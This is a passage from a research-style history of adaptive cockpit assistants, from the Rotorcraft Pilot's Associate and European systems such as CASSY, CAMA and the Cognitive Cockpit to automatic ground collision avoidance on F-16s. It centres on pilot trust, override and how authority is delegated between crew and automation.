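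All eight pilots left every behaviour switched on throughout their full missions with the associate, although they could turn any of them off on the TAILOR page. This is better evidence of acceptance than a questionnaire because it records what the pilots did. But there were only eight pilots, and they had just spent two weeks learning the system and knew that its builders were evaluating it. Crew members also shared each mission, so their scores were not fully independent. The study reported no objective data on whether crews survived more often or found more targets, because the team was still analysing those data when it published the ratings.

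The choice of functions is the main limit on what the ratings can explain. A pilot could reverse any of the four display changes within moments, and none of them moved the helicopter or fired a weapon. No pilot in the study tried the behaviour that would have handed over actual work.

### A display of what the software had inferred

The Crew Coordination and Task Awareness display was a set of four small illuminated text buttons at the upper right of each pilot's main panel. They showed the current mission phase as the software inferred it, the pilot's most important task, the copilot's most important task and the software's own. A pilot could press a button to override the inference and enter a different phase or task. The designers had not had anything like this display in earlier associates.

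In the fighter program, a pilot might learn of a mistaken inference only when the wrong information appeared. With the new helicopter display, if the software inferred an attack when the crew wanted to slip past, either pilot could read "attack" on the panel and replace it, which corrected all the pages, symbols and map settings at once. As Miller and Dorneich put it, the pilot could in effect tell the software to stop helping with an attack that was not going to happen. Each panel also showed both crew members' tasks, so they could notice when they were working on different things. The later British Cognitive Cockpit used a similar exchange to correct the software in flight.

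Pilots rated the usefulness of the four buttons at 4.4, 4.3, 4.3 and 4.0, an average of 4.25, though some complained of too little training in using them. The button for the software's own task scored lowest.

Funk and Miller used this result to argue more generally that software adapting to a complicated situation must either ask the user for guidance, which adds work, or act on its own inferences, which makes it less predictable. They doubted that any design could avoid both problems. They also argued that accuracy would not be enough, because a pilot in combat may distrust a partner that always silently provides the right information. They gave the example of a driver who mentions needing milk and whose car navigation system then says to turn right. Unless the system also shows that it has changed the destination, the driver can't tell whether the turn leads to the shop or to the original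 destination. They admitted that they had, to some extent, made the Pilot's Associate too autonomous.

The simulation did not test this argument, though it is persuasive. Crews flew with the complete associate or without it, and none flew with the associate but without the display. The high ratings show that pilots liked the buttons. The designers cautiously interpreted the buttons as the reason pilots tolerated the software's errors. Pilots also rated the manager as almost always predictable, which may have done as much to make them tolerate the errors.

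Miller turned the experience into rules of etiquette for software that adapts to its users. Under two of these rules, the software should make its errors "very, very easy to override and correct" and should let the human tell it when it is wrong, then get out of the way.

### From the simulator to the air

The system first flew on 2 October 1998, in a modified prototype of the AH-64D Apache Longbow. Boeing (1998) reported that the flight confirmed the new cockpit worked with the aircraft, and that tests with the associate as the main control system for the mission equipment were due to begin that month. By late July 1999, when the Army showed the prototype to reporters at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, it had logged more than 90 flight hours, according to Boeing (1999). The company added that the technology needed more tests before the Army could field it.

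In October, after two months of flights at Yuma, Boeing (1999) reported more than 91 successful sorties. The associate ranked targets, chose battle positions and coordinated the handover of targets between aircraft. It could also "initiate actions on contact", but the pilot could accept or reject anything it suggested. These announcements include flight counts and lists of functions, but no workload scores, override rates or comparisons with an ordinary Apache. The flights are therefore evidence that the software could run aboard a real helicopter, but they provide little evidence about whether crews trusted it there.

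Pilots' attitudes shaped the limits on the software from the start. Miller and Dorneich recalled that associate programs struggled with "conservative, mistrusting" pilots who often refused to use the software in realistic settings unless they could control or at least override it. If pilots gave permission, usually before the mission, associates could operate communications, sensors, flight controls and even weapons systems. Besides the practical reason for the restriction, Miller and Dorneich gave a moral one: a pilot who is responsible for what the aircraft does must have final authority over it.

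### Where the work went

The Army planned to install the associate in 218 older Apaches that it would rebuild from 2007, Lopez reported in Flight International. It had not decided whether to add the associate to the 530 aircraft covered by an existing contract and a pending one, and it was considering versions for the Comanche scout helicopter and a command version of the Black Hawk. In 2006, Miller and Dorneich listed several Army research projects that continued the work, including a Warfighter's Associate and a Mobile Commander's Associate. But the most widely deployed associate they named was Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, which came from separate research.

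Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate data set for shift to UCAV program* reported that, as the Army contract ended, the results were also going to the Uncrewed Combat Air Vehicle that Boeing was building with DARPA. Lopez said the software would help an operator on the ground plan routes and carry out missions. Boeing officials thought that related software could also go aboard the aircraft, where it could react instantly to a missile launch. In the helicopter, such software offered a plan that the crew could reject. If an uncrewed aircraft must react before a distant operator can answer, the software has to act without waiting for approval. It could therefore go from advising on threats to responding to them because the operator was far away, even if it planned no better than before.

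Honeywell had meanwhile begun to adapt the ideas for industry. *Abnormal Situation Management in Petrochemical Plants* (Cochran, Miller and Bullemer, 1996) described AEGIS, an assistant for operators dealing with leaks, equipment faults and other disruptions that automatic controls could not handle. A Honeywell-led consortium had a $16.6 million program to show that it was feasible. The engineers borrowed little of the cockpit software's structure, because no two plants are alike and a plant might pay between $10,000 and $1 million for a system, against perhaps $10 million for an aircraft. But they expected to reuse most of the method for managing information, which was to establish what people are doing, what they need to know, which displays are free and what matters most.

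The rule about who has authority was harder to transfer from aircraft to plants. For the aircraft, Cochran and colleagues restated the fighter program's rule that the pilot is in charge. A plant had 5 to 15 main users, none of whom could act as independently as a pilot, and some decisions could wait for hours. The software's freedom there would depend on the situation, the policies of the company and its supervisors, and the operator's preference. Management could therefore widen or narrow the delegation without the operator's agreement.

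The Army later returned to helicopter cockpits that adapt to their crews. *Flight Test Results for a New Mission-Adaptive Autonomy System* (2016) covers tests on a Black Hawk in which pilots could select automation that avoided obstacles and threats and searched for safe landing areas. Like the associate's four buttons, the cockpit displays showed the crew the automation's status and intended actions. Pilots could redirect the automation or return to conventional control at any time.

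That system then served as the automation in a simulator experiment for the Army's Holistic Situational Awareness-Decision Making program, which aims to adjust cockpit aids to a pilot's mental workload. The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate had estimated workload from the tasks in progress. In *Operator State Monitoring for Workload Prediction and Management*, Godfroy-Cooper, Miller and colleagues tried to measure it in the pilot. Five Army test pilots flew simulated medical evacuations in poor visibility, with obstacle warnings and automated flight control switched on or off, while the researchers recorded brain activity, heart rate, eye movements and control inputs. Preliminary results in 2022 supported the researchers' choice of conditions for raising and lowering workload, and showed that pilots could rate their own workload while flying. The experiment tested the measurements such a system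 would need before it could adapt to the pilot.

Miller and Dorneich had already identified a danger in this approach. A pilot may appear relaxed because the automation is doing the hard part, and software that relies only on bodily signals could then hand back a task the pilot can't manage. The Army program's design partly addresses this, since its software is also supposed to take account of the mission phase and the workload likely to come next.

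## European cockpit assistants, 1990 to 2002: setting the machine's authority in advance

The Cognitive Cockpit, a British Ministry of Defence project, was an attempt to combine a pilot's bodily signals with knowledge of the mission. Before take-off, the pilot set how much authority the software had over each task and agreed the conditions under which that authority could increase or decrease in flight. German and French teams were working on the problem of crew overload in the same period. The Germans compared what a crew did with a model of what it should be doing, while the French planned to offer a fighter pilot a short list of actions to choose from.

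### Germany: a mistake or a change of plan?

The University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university, developed the Cockpit Assistant System (CASSY) with the manufacturer Dornier for civil flying. M. Gerlach and Reiner Onken described it at a 1994 workshop in Cambridge, in proceedings published by Wright Laboratory. They attributed about 75 percent of aircraft accidents to human error, mostly by overburdened pilots. They therefore argued that an assistant should draw the crew's attention to the most urgent task and, if the crew still had too much to do, turn the situation into one they could handle normally.

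CASSY worked in a continuous cycle:

1. A planner calculated a complete flight plan, which the crew accepted or changed.
2. A model of pilot behaviour worked out what the crew should be doing at that point in the plan, and how far speed, height or heading could stray. The engineers based it on pilots' handbooks and air traffic rules, then adjusted it to the individual pilot.
3. The software compared these expectations with the aircraft's actual readings.
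4. If a reading fell outside the limits, the software checked whether the crew's behaviour matched a stored intention, such as abandoning a landing or flying round a thunderstorm.
5. If it found a match, it replanned the flight. If not, it treated the deviation as an error and warned the crew.

The last step spared the crew from explaining every change of plan to a computer. But if a crew's mistake resembled a stored intention, the assistant could revise the plan instead of warning them. CASSY limited the harm from such an error by leaving the flying to the crew. Gerlach and Onken wrote that such an assistant was "far from holding any final decision authority".

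In June 1994 the team flew CASSY for 11 hours in ATTAS, a research aircraft with an experimental single-seat cockpit in its cabin. The flights went from Braunschweig to Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hannover, where the crew broke off the approach and returned. The simulator could not reproduce the dense air traffic around these airports. Two pilots flew with the system, and Lufthansa pilots observed or acted as second pilot. According to Gerlach and Onken, CASSY worked from take-off to landing, fitted controllers' instructions into its plan and detected pilots' errors, some of them deliberate. They described wrong warnings as infrequent and not critical but gave no counts.

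Onken (1999), in *The Cognitive Cockpit Assistant Systems CASSY/CAMA*, concluded that engineers could now turn the requirements of human-centred automation into clear specifications. CASSY's flights support this for civil aviation, where handbooks and regulations already define much of what a crew should do. Combat has fewer such rules, and a good crew may deliberately do what an enemy does not expect.

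The military successor, Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA), was for transport crews flying low through defended territory. It added a planner that looked for a low-risk route around known missile sites and behind high ground. Two of its engineers, Brugger and Hertweck, specified in the Wright Laboratory proceedings that CAMA "does not make autonomous decisions" and would not intervene in the weapon system without an order from the crew. Lenz and Onken report in *Pilot's assistant in tactical transport missions* (2000) that CAMA produced a route within seconds, which the crew could accept, modify or reject.

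Ten German Air Force transport pilots tried CAMA in the university's simulator in November 1997 and May 1998, after little training. Each flew three missions, which included a low-level run past missile sites to a drop zone. The researchers added bad weather, crossing traffic, new missile sites and changes of destination to keep the workload realistic. The pilots rated the system from 1 (best) to 7 (worst), and Lenz and Onken report that the pilots thought it increased flight safety, mission efficiency and the chance of survival. These ratings are weaker evidence than the American helicopter trial because they are opinions, not a comparison with the same missions flown without CAMA. In March 2000 experienced air force transport pilots also flew with CAMA in ATTAS.

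### France: a short choice that the pilot can understand

The French defence procurement agency began the Copilote Électronique in 1986, aiming to put an expert assistant into combat aircraft by about 2010. In 1994 it funded three more years of work on a version for the Rafale fighter. Thierry Joubert and colleagues explained in the Wright Laboratory proceedings that the assistant would sift a large amount of raw information and offer the pilot a restricted choice of actions. After the pilot chose one, the software would examine its consequences before carrying it out.

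Specialists in aerospace medicine drew up rules for this help. Pilots often compromise between the ideal response and the mental effort they have available, so the software should not look for the best possible plan if the pilot has no time to understand it. The assistant should also recognise its own limits and adapt to how each pilot organises work. Under these rules, a pilot's approval is useful only if the pilot understands the proposal, and a simple "accept" button does not guarantee that understanding.

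The project could not yet show whether pilots would accept such help. Its next goal was to simulate strike and escort missions on the ground, though not necessarily in real time. Five companies were dividing up the work and still trying to define a common language for their modules to exchange plans and goals.

### What nine British aircrew would delegate

Before the Cognitive Cockpit, Britain ran a five-year project on a Mission Management Aid for a single-seat attack aircraft. It began in 1988 and ended with a workstation assessment by nine aircrew, which J. M. Davies of British Aerospace reported in the Wright Laboratory proceedings. In a simulated attack on a power station, the software checked fuel and timing, proposed new routes around missile sites, armed the weapons near the target, and released chaff to create false radar echoes and flares to distract heat-seeking missiles.

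For each task, the aircrew chose whether the software should act without informing the pilot, act and give feedback, or wait for an instruction. They agreed that it could do the basic monitoring without informing them. Eight of the nine wanted it to wait for an instruction before changing the route. Two were concerned that the route planner ignored factors they would normally consider, such as the weather. The aircrew would let the software act and give feedback on most other tasks, although three had doubts about letting it handle defensive options and two about automatic arming.

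Nine people watched what Davies called more a demonstration than an assessment, so their answers can't show how much authority pilots in general would give the software. But the answers varied by task, and the objection to automatic rerouting was that the software lacked information the pilot had.

### The three parts of the Cognitive Cockpit

The Cognitive Cockpit was a three-year project at Farnborough. Taylor, Brown and Dickson presented its design in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition* at a NATO symposium in 2002. The design had three main modules.

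The Situation Assessment Support System monitored the aircraft and its surroundings and recommended actions. The team collected specialists' knowledge about following the plan, aircraft health, attacking a target and responding to threats. It built and demonstrated working functions that gave advice on defensive equipment and rerouting.

The Cognition Monitor estimated how well the pilot was coping, from four kinds of measure:

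- physiological, including electrical activity in the brain, heart rate, breathing and skin temperature
- behavioural, such as where the pilot was looking and which controls the pilot used
- subjective, meaning the workload that people reported when doing a particular task
- contextual, including the aircraft's attitude and height, the forces on the pilot and nearby threats

Any one of these can mislead, so the monitor combined them. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is accelerating with its nose down. The inner ear can make this feel like level flight. A pilot looking outside would see the problem, but this one is studying a digital map. The aircraft's instruments show the descent, the pilot's gaze and use of the map show where the pilot is paying attention, and brain activity suggests heavy visual and spatial work. A pilot reading the same map in level flight might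 have similar brain activity, but the combined signals suggest that this pilot may not notice the danger.

The third module, the Tasking Interface Manager, combined these assessments with the mission plan. It tracked which tasks were pending, active or complete, decided how forcefully to present each message, and managed the division of work. The designers drew on the U.S. Army's helicopter associate for the idea that pilots should be able to give tasks to software as they would to a skilled crew member.

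### Six levels of authority

The rules for dividing the work were called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). They had three modes: commanded, assisted and automatic. The assisted mode had four levels, named after army terms for one unit's support of another.

| Level | Computer's autonomy, in the scheme's wording | Pilot's authority, in the scheme's wording | What happens if the pilot does nothing |
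|---|---|---|---|
| 5, Automatic | "Full" | "Interrupt" | The computer acts |
| 4, Direct Support | "Advised action unless revoked" | "Revoking action" | The computer acts |
| 3, In Support | "Advice, and if authorised, action" | "Acceptance of advice and authorising action" | The computer does not act |
| 2, Advisory | "Advice" | "Acceptance of advice" | The computer does not act |
| 1, At Call | "Advice only if requested" | "Full" | The computer gives no advice |
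| 0, Commanded | "None" | "Full" | The computer stays out of the task |

At level 2, the computer gives advice, and the pilot has to carry out any advice they accept. At level 3, the pilot must approve an action before the computer takes it. At level 4, the pilot can veto an action. At level 5, the computer has standing permission to act, and the pilot can interrupt it.

The designers called the arrangement "contractual autonomy", from a term aircrew use in cooperative air defence. The pilot could accept personal default levels, choose others while planning the mission, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen, or buttons on the throttle and stick. The pilot could also agree rules under which the software would change a level on its own initiative. Unlike the American levels proposed in 1988, PACT let the pilot change the level for one task without changing the rest.

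Taylor and colleagues say that the pilot keeps authority and delegates responsibility, by which they mean the work of performing the tasks. At levels 4 and 5, however, the computer also gains some authority, because it can begin an action without fresh approval.

### A missile site on the way home

In the project's storyboard, an imaginary single-seat fighter is returning from an attack on an airfield at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground. The radar of an SA-8 missile system comes on, and the assistant, nicknamed ODIN, responds according to the levels the pilot has already set. The storyboard has no level for firing a weapon, so the last row of this table is an illustration.

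| Task | Level | What ODIN does | If the pilot does not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radar | 3 | Offers to start jamming | The offer lapses |
| Turning across the radar beam | 2 | Recommends a turn, which the pilot must fly | The aircraft does not turn |
| Releasing chaff, with plenty left | 5 | Releases it | ODIN releases it |
| Releasing chaff, with less than 30 percent left | 4 | Announces that it is about to release it | ODIN releases it |
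| Choosing a new route home | 2 | Shows two routes and recommends one | The aircraft stays on its old course |
| Firing at the missile site (illustrative) | 0 | Nothing | Nothing happens |

Chaff is the clearest example of how the earlier agreement works. On the ground, the pilot has in effect decided whether ODIN may release chaff without asking and whether it may continue to do so when supplies run low. In flight, ODIN therefore releases the first chaff immediately. Once the stock falls below 30 percent, it switches to level 4 and gives the pilot a chance to cancel. The pilot can inspect the reason for the change but doesn't have to decide on it while a missile approaches.

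The choice of route, by contrast, is set at level 2, so the pilot still has to judge ODIN's advice. After a missile explodes close by, the aircraft begins to lose fuel, and ODIN calculates two routes to another airfield. The pilot asks for details by voice, chooses the recommended route and flies it. ODIN also suggests dropping the external fuel tanks, but the pilot does not respond, so the tanks stay on.

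With weapons at level 0, ODIN would not fire at the missile site or suggest doing so, even if a shot offered the best protection. At level 3 it could propose an attack and fire after the pilot agreed, and at level 4 it could end up firing because the pilot was too busy to refuse. The scheme does not rule out level 4 for weapons, so any ban would have to come from the pilot, the designers or commanders.

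The evidence from trials is thin. Squadron Leader Phil O'Dell, a Royal Air Force test pilot, flew the storyboard's events repeatedly and successfully, and the team held a final demonstration for the Ministry of Defence on 23 March 2001. Taylor and colleagues report no workload scores, error rates or comparison with an unaided pilot. They designed the mission to be too hard for a pilot without such help, so it was well suited to demonstrating the system but not to measuring its value in ordinary missions.

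### Why pilots resisted the safety net

The Cognitive Cockpit also grew out of an older and more controversial idea, a "safety net" that would detect an incapacitated pilot, take control temporarily and return it when the pilot recovered. Since the late 1980s, researchers had worried about pilots who lost consciousness in hard turns or became spatially disoriented, meaning that they misjudged the aircraft's position, attitude or motion. According to figures that Taylor and colleagues cite, disorientation accounted for 20.2 percent of the U.S. Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, with 60 deaths and costs of more than $1.4 billion.

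Aircrew accepted the idea only cautiously. They questioned whether the monitoring would be reliable and whether an automatic recovery would make tactical sense. A false alarm could take control from a healthy pilot during combat, and even a justified climb away from the ground could expose a low-flying aircraft to missiles. By 2002 air forces had adopted several parts of the concept, such as automatic protection against high acceleration and limits on dangerous manoeuvres, but not the complete system. According to the paper, the need to override the pilot "proved hard to sell".

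Group Captain G. A. Miller, an RAF officer in the Ministry of Defence, had expressed a similar view in his opening address to the 1994 workshop, which Wright Laboratory published. As a squadron commander, he had let crews fly low in poor weather using terrain-following radar because the pilot could monitor and override it, but he would not have trusted the electronics alone. He would let machines decide routine matters in which mistakes were tolerable. He expected designers to need a range of predictable automation levels for tasks between these routine matters and life-threatening situations.

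Under the Cognitive Cockpit's agreements, if the pilot seemed disoriented, the software would raise its own authority only in ways the pilot had approved before flight. If the pilot was unaware of the disorientation, the software would mainly give warnings and advice, and its support for avoiding the ground would rise to level 3. If the pilot knew about the disorientation but could not overcome it, support for recovering the aircraft would rise to level 4. The software would then act unless the pilot revoked the action, so in principle the pilot still had the final say.

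This reply best explains where the machine's authority comes from. A pilot who says before take-off, "If I lose consciousness, level the wings," has made a real decision. But an unconscious pilot can't revoke anything, so level 4 then works like level 5. A disoriented pilot can revoke a recovery, but may do so because the correct attitude feels wrong.

Under the agreement, the software also decides whether the pilot is incapacitated. The pilot has consented to help when incapacitated, but not to every judgement the software might base on sensor readings. The team's analysis suggests that incapacity is hardest to judge in the most dangerous case, when the pilot doesn't know that anything is wrong. Such a pilot may have a normal heart rate and relaxed brain activity, whereas one who is dealing with the problem may show clear signs of stress. The designers therefore relied mainly on the aircraft's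 movements to detect when an unaware pilot was in danger.

### Can a pilot foresee the cases?

Tasks such as releasing chaff are the easiest to authorize in advance. The purpose changes little from one missile to the next and the aircraft can track how much chaff is left, so a pilot can approve the releases as a class without picturing each one.

The storyboard shows how the effects of agreements become harder to foresee when the agreements interact. Late in the mission, ODIN infers that the pilot is under stress and less capable than usual. It raises electronic countermeasures and flares from level 3 to level 4, as agreed before flight, because the route home crosses the range of another missile system. But it also lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from level 3 to level 2 because the aircraft is short of fuel, so the pilot must fly any evasive turn by hand despite being judged less capable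 than usual.

Each change makes sense alone. A pilot who loses capacity needs more help, and an aircraft with little fuel should not make turns that burn a lot of it without the pilot's involvement. But the pilot might reject the combination if asked directly. Even five tasks with six possible levels each allow 7,776 combinations, and the right one may depend on fuel, weapons, terrain and the enemy's position.

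The storyboard is also unclear about the level at which ODIN releases flares. ODIN releases them at level 5 against the first missile, but the storyboard later gives 3 as the planned level for flares on the way home. An unstated rule for emergencies could explain the difference, but a pilot would need to know that rule to predict what the assistant would do. This difficulty arises even in a scripted mission, where every event was known in advance.

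Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that specialists still had to supply much of the knowledge needed to choose the right action for an impaired or unconscious pilot. Their reply to the objection about the safety net therefore relied on agreements whose contents nobody had fully worked out. Gerlach and Onken had already warned in the Wright Laboratory proceedings that systems with fixed strategies might fail in unforeseen situations that human pilots might handle because of their broader experience. A discussion group at the same workshop expected future missions to be so unpredictable that software tailored to a limited set of them would go out of date.

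The designers provided ways to correct a poor agreement. ODIN announces each change of level and displays it on a page where the pilot can question or reverse it. This is useful when the pilot has attention to spare, but in the storyboard the changes occur because the pilot seems to have too little, and checking them means looking down at a display again.

Advance agreement therefore preserves a pilot's authority better for actions the pilot can reasonably picture beforehand, such as releasing a decoy, than for open-ended choices, such as a route through changing defences. Most of the nine aircrew who assessed the Mission Management Aid made much the same distinction when they refused automatic rerouting.

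The Munich group continued to develop assistants that vary how much they intervene. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Operator/Pilot Assistance* describes software that holds back while a mission is going well and intervenes more strongly as urgency increases. This reduces the need to list every case before flight, but the software must then determine what is urgent. Automatic ground collision avoidance, the override that air forces later accepted, had to determine only whether the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

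## Automatic ground collision avoidance: a machine that may override the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot, without first getting the pilot's approval. Aircrew had been wary of a broader system that would take over whenever a pilot seemed incapacitated, and at first they resisted Auto GCAS too. But ordinary American squadrons have flown F-16s with it since 2014.

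Automatic ground collision avoidance is designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is disoriented, unconscious after a hard turn, or too busy to notice. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26 percent of the U.S. Air Force's aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

### Thirty years from test aircraft to squadron

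*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) traces work on automatic ground collision avoidance to 1984 and an experimental fighter, the AFTI/F-16. The first version worked in only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and manoeuvres. It relied on a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground beneath the aircraft and so gives little notice of a hillside ahead. Between 1990 and 1992 engineers added a stored digital map of the terrain.

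For years the system was there mainly to support other tests on the same aircraft. In 1995 it prevented the loss of that aircraft, the AFTI/F-16, according to *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (2009) by Mark Skoog, who managed the later test project for NASA. By 1996 the Air Force had run out of money for the work, and the team found a partner in Sweden. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) describes a design meant for both the F-16 and the Swedish JAS 39. In 1998 the team flew a version that covered the aircraft's full range of flight.

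Another 16 years passed before squadrons received it, partly because of attitudes. Koltai, Ho and colleagues (2014) found in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that combat systems often had priority over safety systems for funding, and that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash. Accident statistics created pressure to change. In May 2003 the Secretary of Defense ordered the services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that years of adding ground-warning systems had not changed the rate of ground collisions, and that fighters could meet the goal only with an automatic system. Supporters marketed the system as improving combat ability as well as safety.

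The U.S. Air Force began installing automatic ground collision avoidance on its F-16 Block 40 and 50 aircraft in September 2014, and Lockheed Martin says more than 600 now have it. The system reached the F-35 in 2019 and should eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. Aviation Week reports that the U.S. Navy is about to start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers.

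The latest count of saves dates from December 2026, when Israel was preparing to fit the system to its own F-16s. Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Each save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to make when the pilot was unconscious in a dive. These counts don't measure whether the accident rate fell.

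### From predicted path to recovery

The software repeats the same calculation throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system locates the aircraft over the stored terrain map.
2. The software predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It models a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb, and allows for the aircraft's weight, load and available thrust.
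3. It collects the map's height readings from the area ahead, sorts them into bands by distance and keeps the highest in each band. The result is a side view of the worst ground the aircraft could meet.
4. It compares the recovery path with this profile and adds a margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction.
5. If the path clears the ground, the software does nothing. When the path is about to touch, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull.
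6. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot has control again.

The second step matters most for the pilot's freedom. Because the software tests the escape route rather than the present course, a pilot can dive straight at a mountain as long as a hard pull would still clear it.

A simplified example gives a sense of the time involved. Suppose an aircraft is descending over flat ground at 45 degrees and a constant speed of 250 metres per second. It needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright, then pulls 5 g, of which about 4 g is left to bend the flight path after countering gravity.

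- During the roll, the aircraft loses height at 250 × sin 45°, or about 177 metres per second. In 1.5 seconds it drops about 265 metres.
- During the pull, it follows an arc with a radius of 250² ÷ (4 × 9.81), or about 1,590 metres. Levelling out from 45 degrees costs 1,590 × (1 − cos 45°), or about 465 metres.
- The whole recovery therefore takes about 730 metres.

An aircraft at 1,000 metres has 270 metres to spare and loses them in about 1.5 seconds. Niedober and colleagues cite research showing that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery. If the pilot took 2 seconds to answer a consent prompt issued at 1,000 metres, the answer would come about half a second too late.

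Height alone is a poor trigger. In a 60-degree dive, the same recovery takes about 1,120 metres, so an aircraft at 1,000 metres would already be too low. Earlier designers had used distance from the ground to judge whether an intervention came too soon, but the Auto GCAS team used time.

### Why preventing the crash came third

The designers required the system to do no harm, avoid impeding the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. The first two rules rank above the system's main purpose because each addresses a practical problem.

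Under the first rule, the software may move the aircraft only if doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, a 2025 design paper, specifies part of this requirement: the recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the structure or send the aircraft out of control. The software therefore keeps checking its own data and commands.

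The second rule came from experience with warnings. In *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) identified excessive false warnings as the main limitation of existing systems, because pilots quickly learned to ignore them. Pilots also turned such systems off, which left them with no protection.

To find out what counts as too early, the team had pilots fly toward terrain under different conditions and begin a recovery when they reached their comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The team found that an automatic recovery was acceptable only if it used much of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability and started no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which such a recovery would clear the ground.

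In the 45-degree example, these limits fall at the following heights:

| Event | Seconds before the last possible moment | Height above the ground |
|---|---|---|
| A warning must sound for an alert pilot to react in time | 2 | About 1,085 m |
| Automatic recovery stops being a nuisance | 1.5 | About 1,000 m |
| Recovery must begin | 0 | About 730 m |

A ground collision warning early enough to be useful always sounds while pilots still consider it a nuisance. Niedober and colleagues concluded that nobody can design a nuisance-free warning system for this purpose, and that the recovery has to be automatic. A warning intrudes on the pilot more than an automatic takeover does here, contrary to the usual assumption, because it has to come so early that it also sounds during many dives the pilot intended and would have pulled out of.

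Acting late also avoids much of the problem of inferring the pilot's intent, which had been difficult for the cockpit associates. Five seconds before the last moment to pull up, a dive may be an attack or a mistake. By the time the system acts, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so the software doesn't have to work out the pilot's goals or state of mind.

### Diving at a mountain

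*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Swihart and colleagues, 2011) describes the program that prepared the system for production. The Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin flew a modified F-16D from Edwards Air Force Base in California, and Skoog's briefing explains how they planned to keep the flights safe.

The team simulated every run first. In flight, the crew aimed at a feature such as Warlock Peak while staff in a control room monitored height, dive angle, bank and speed, ready to call an abort. Early runs left the crew at least 4 seconds to react if the system failed to act. The team then reduced this margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping sooner if the crew reached its comfort limit. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, and both upright and inverted flight.

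The aircraft also had a version of the recovery that a disoriented pilot could trigger and the autopilot would then fly. Because it required the pilot's approval before acting, it helped only pilots who recognised that they were in trouble. The team used it to work out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots.

Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. The final flight combined re-creations of typical F-16 accidents with low flying meant to provoke unwanted activations. A Lockheed Martin engineer who had flown on many of the runs said that dirt came up off the desert floor and that there were no unwanted activations.

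Engineers estimate that the system can prevent 98 percent of these crashes. The figure comes from comparing the system's performance with past accidents, so it depends on future accidents resembling them. Edwards AFB's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that after 2010 engineers made small changes to the predictions, height margins, recoveries and displays to protect more of the aircraft's flight envelope and reduce unwanted activations.

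### What pilots thought of it

According to U.S. Air Force slides in ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), the system "met fierce resistance from the pilot community" despite its potential to save lives. Researchers from the Air Force, NASA and California State University, Northridge, used an online survey and interviews to study how that attitude changed among 15 test pilots who had flown the system.

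In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and next because it was reliable in tests. The pilots also liked the manoeuvre, a wings-level 5 g pull, because they had learned to do the same themselves. Sixty-five percent of the pilots and 80 percent of 15 engineers on the project would accept automation at step 7 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer does the whole job and then tells the human.

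Koltai and colleagues asked the pilots to mark on a graph how much they trusted the system and how capable they thought it was. The 11 who did so generally began with less trust than the system's capability justified. Their trust then moved closer to that level, though they remained slightly sceptical. Several thought the system would help their colleagues but that they wouldn't need it themselves.

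Too much trust was also a danger. Three of the 15 said that having the system would change how they flew, and one pilot reported flying lower more comfortably with it. The head-up display shows two arrowheads that move together as a collision approaches and meet when the system takes over. Pilots valued the notice, but a bold pilot could also use the arrowheads to judge how much lower to fly. Pilots who tested the system during development typically wanted the arrowheads off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on.

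These pilots had helped to develop or test the system, which may have biased them in its favour, and interviews can't establish what caused their trust. Both groups were most uncertain about how squadron pilots would react, and *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) is more useful on that question. It interviewed Air Force F-16 pilots and found that they generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately, partly because it had saved lives. They tended to blame faults on hardware. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, pilots said that activations had not harmed the system's reputation.

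### Stopping the recovery, and the crashes that remain

A pilot who leaves Auto GCAS on gives it standing permission to take control. The pilot can withdraw that permission by switching the system off, or avoid a takeover by pulling up first. Lockheed Martin says the system also has an override function.

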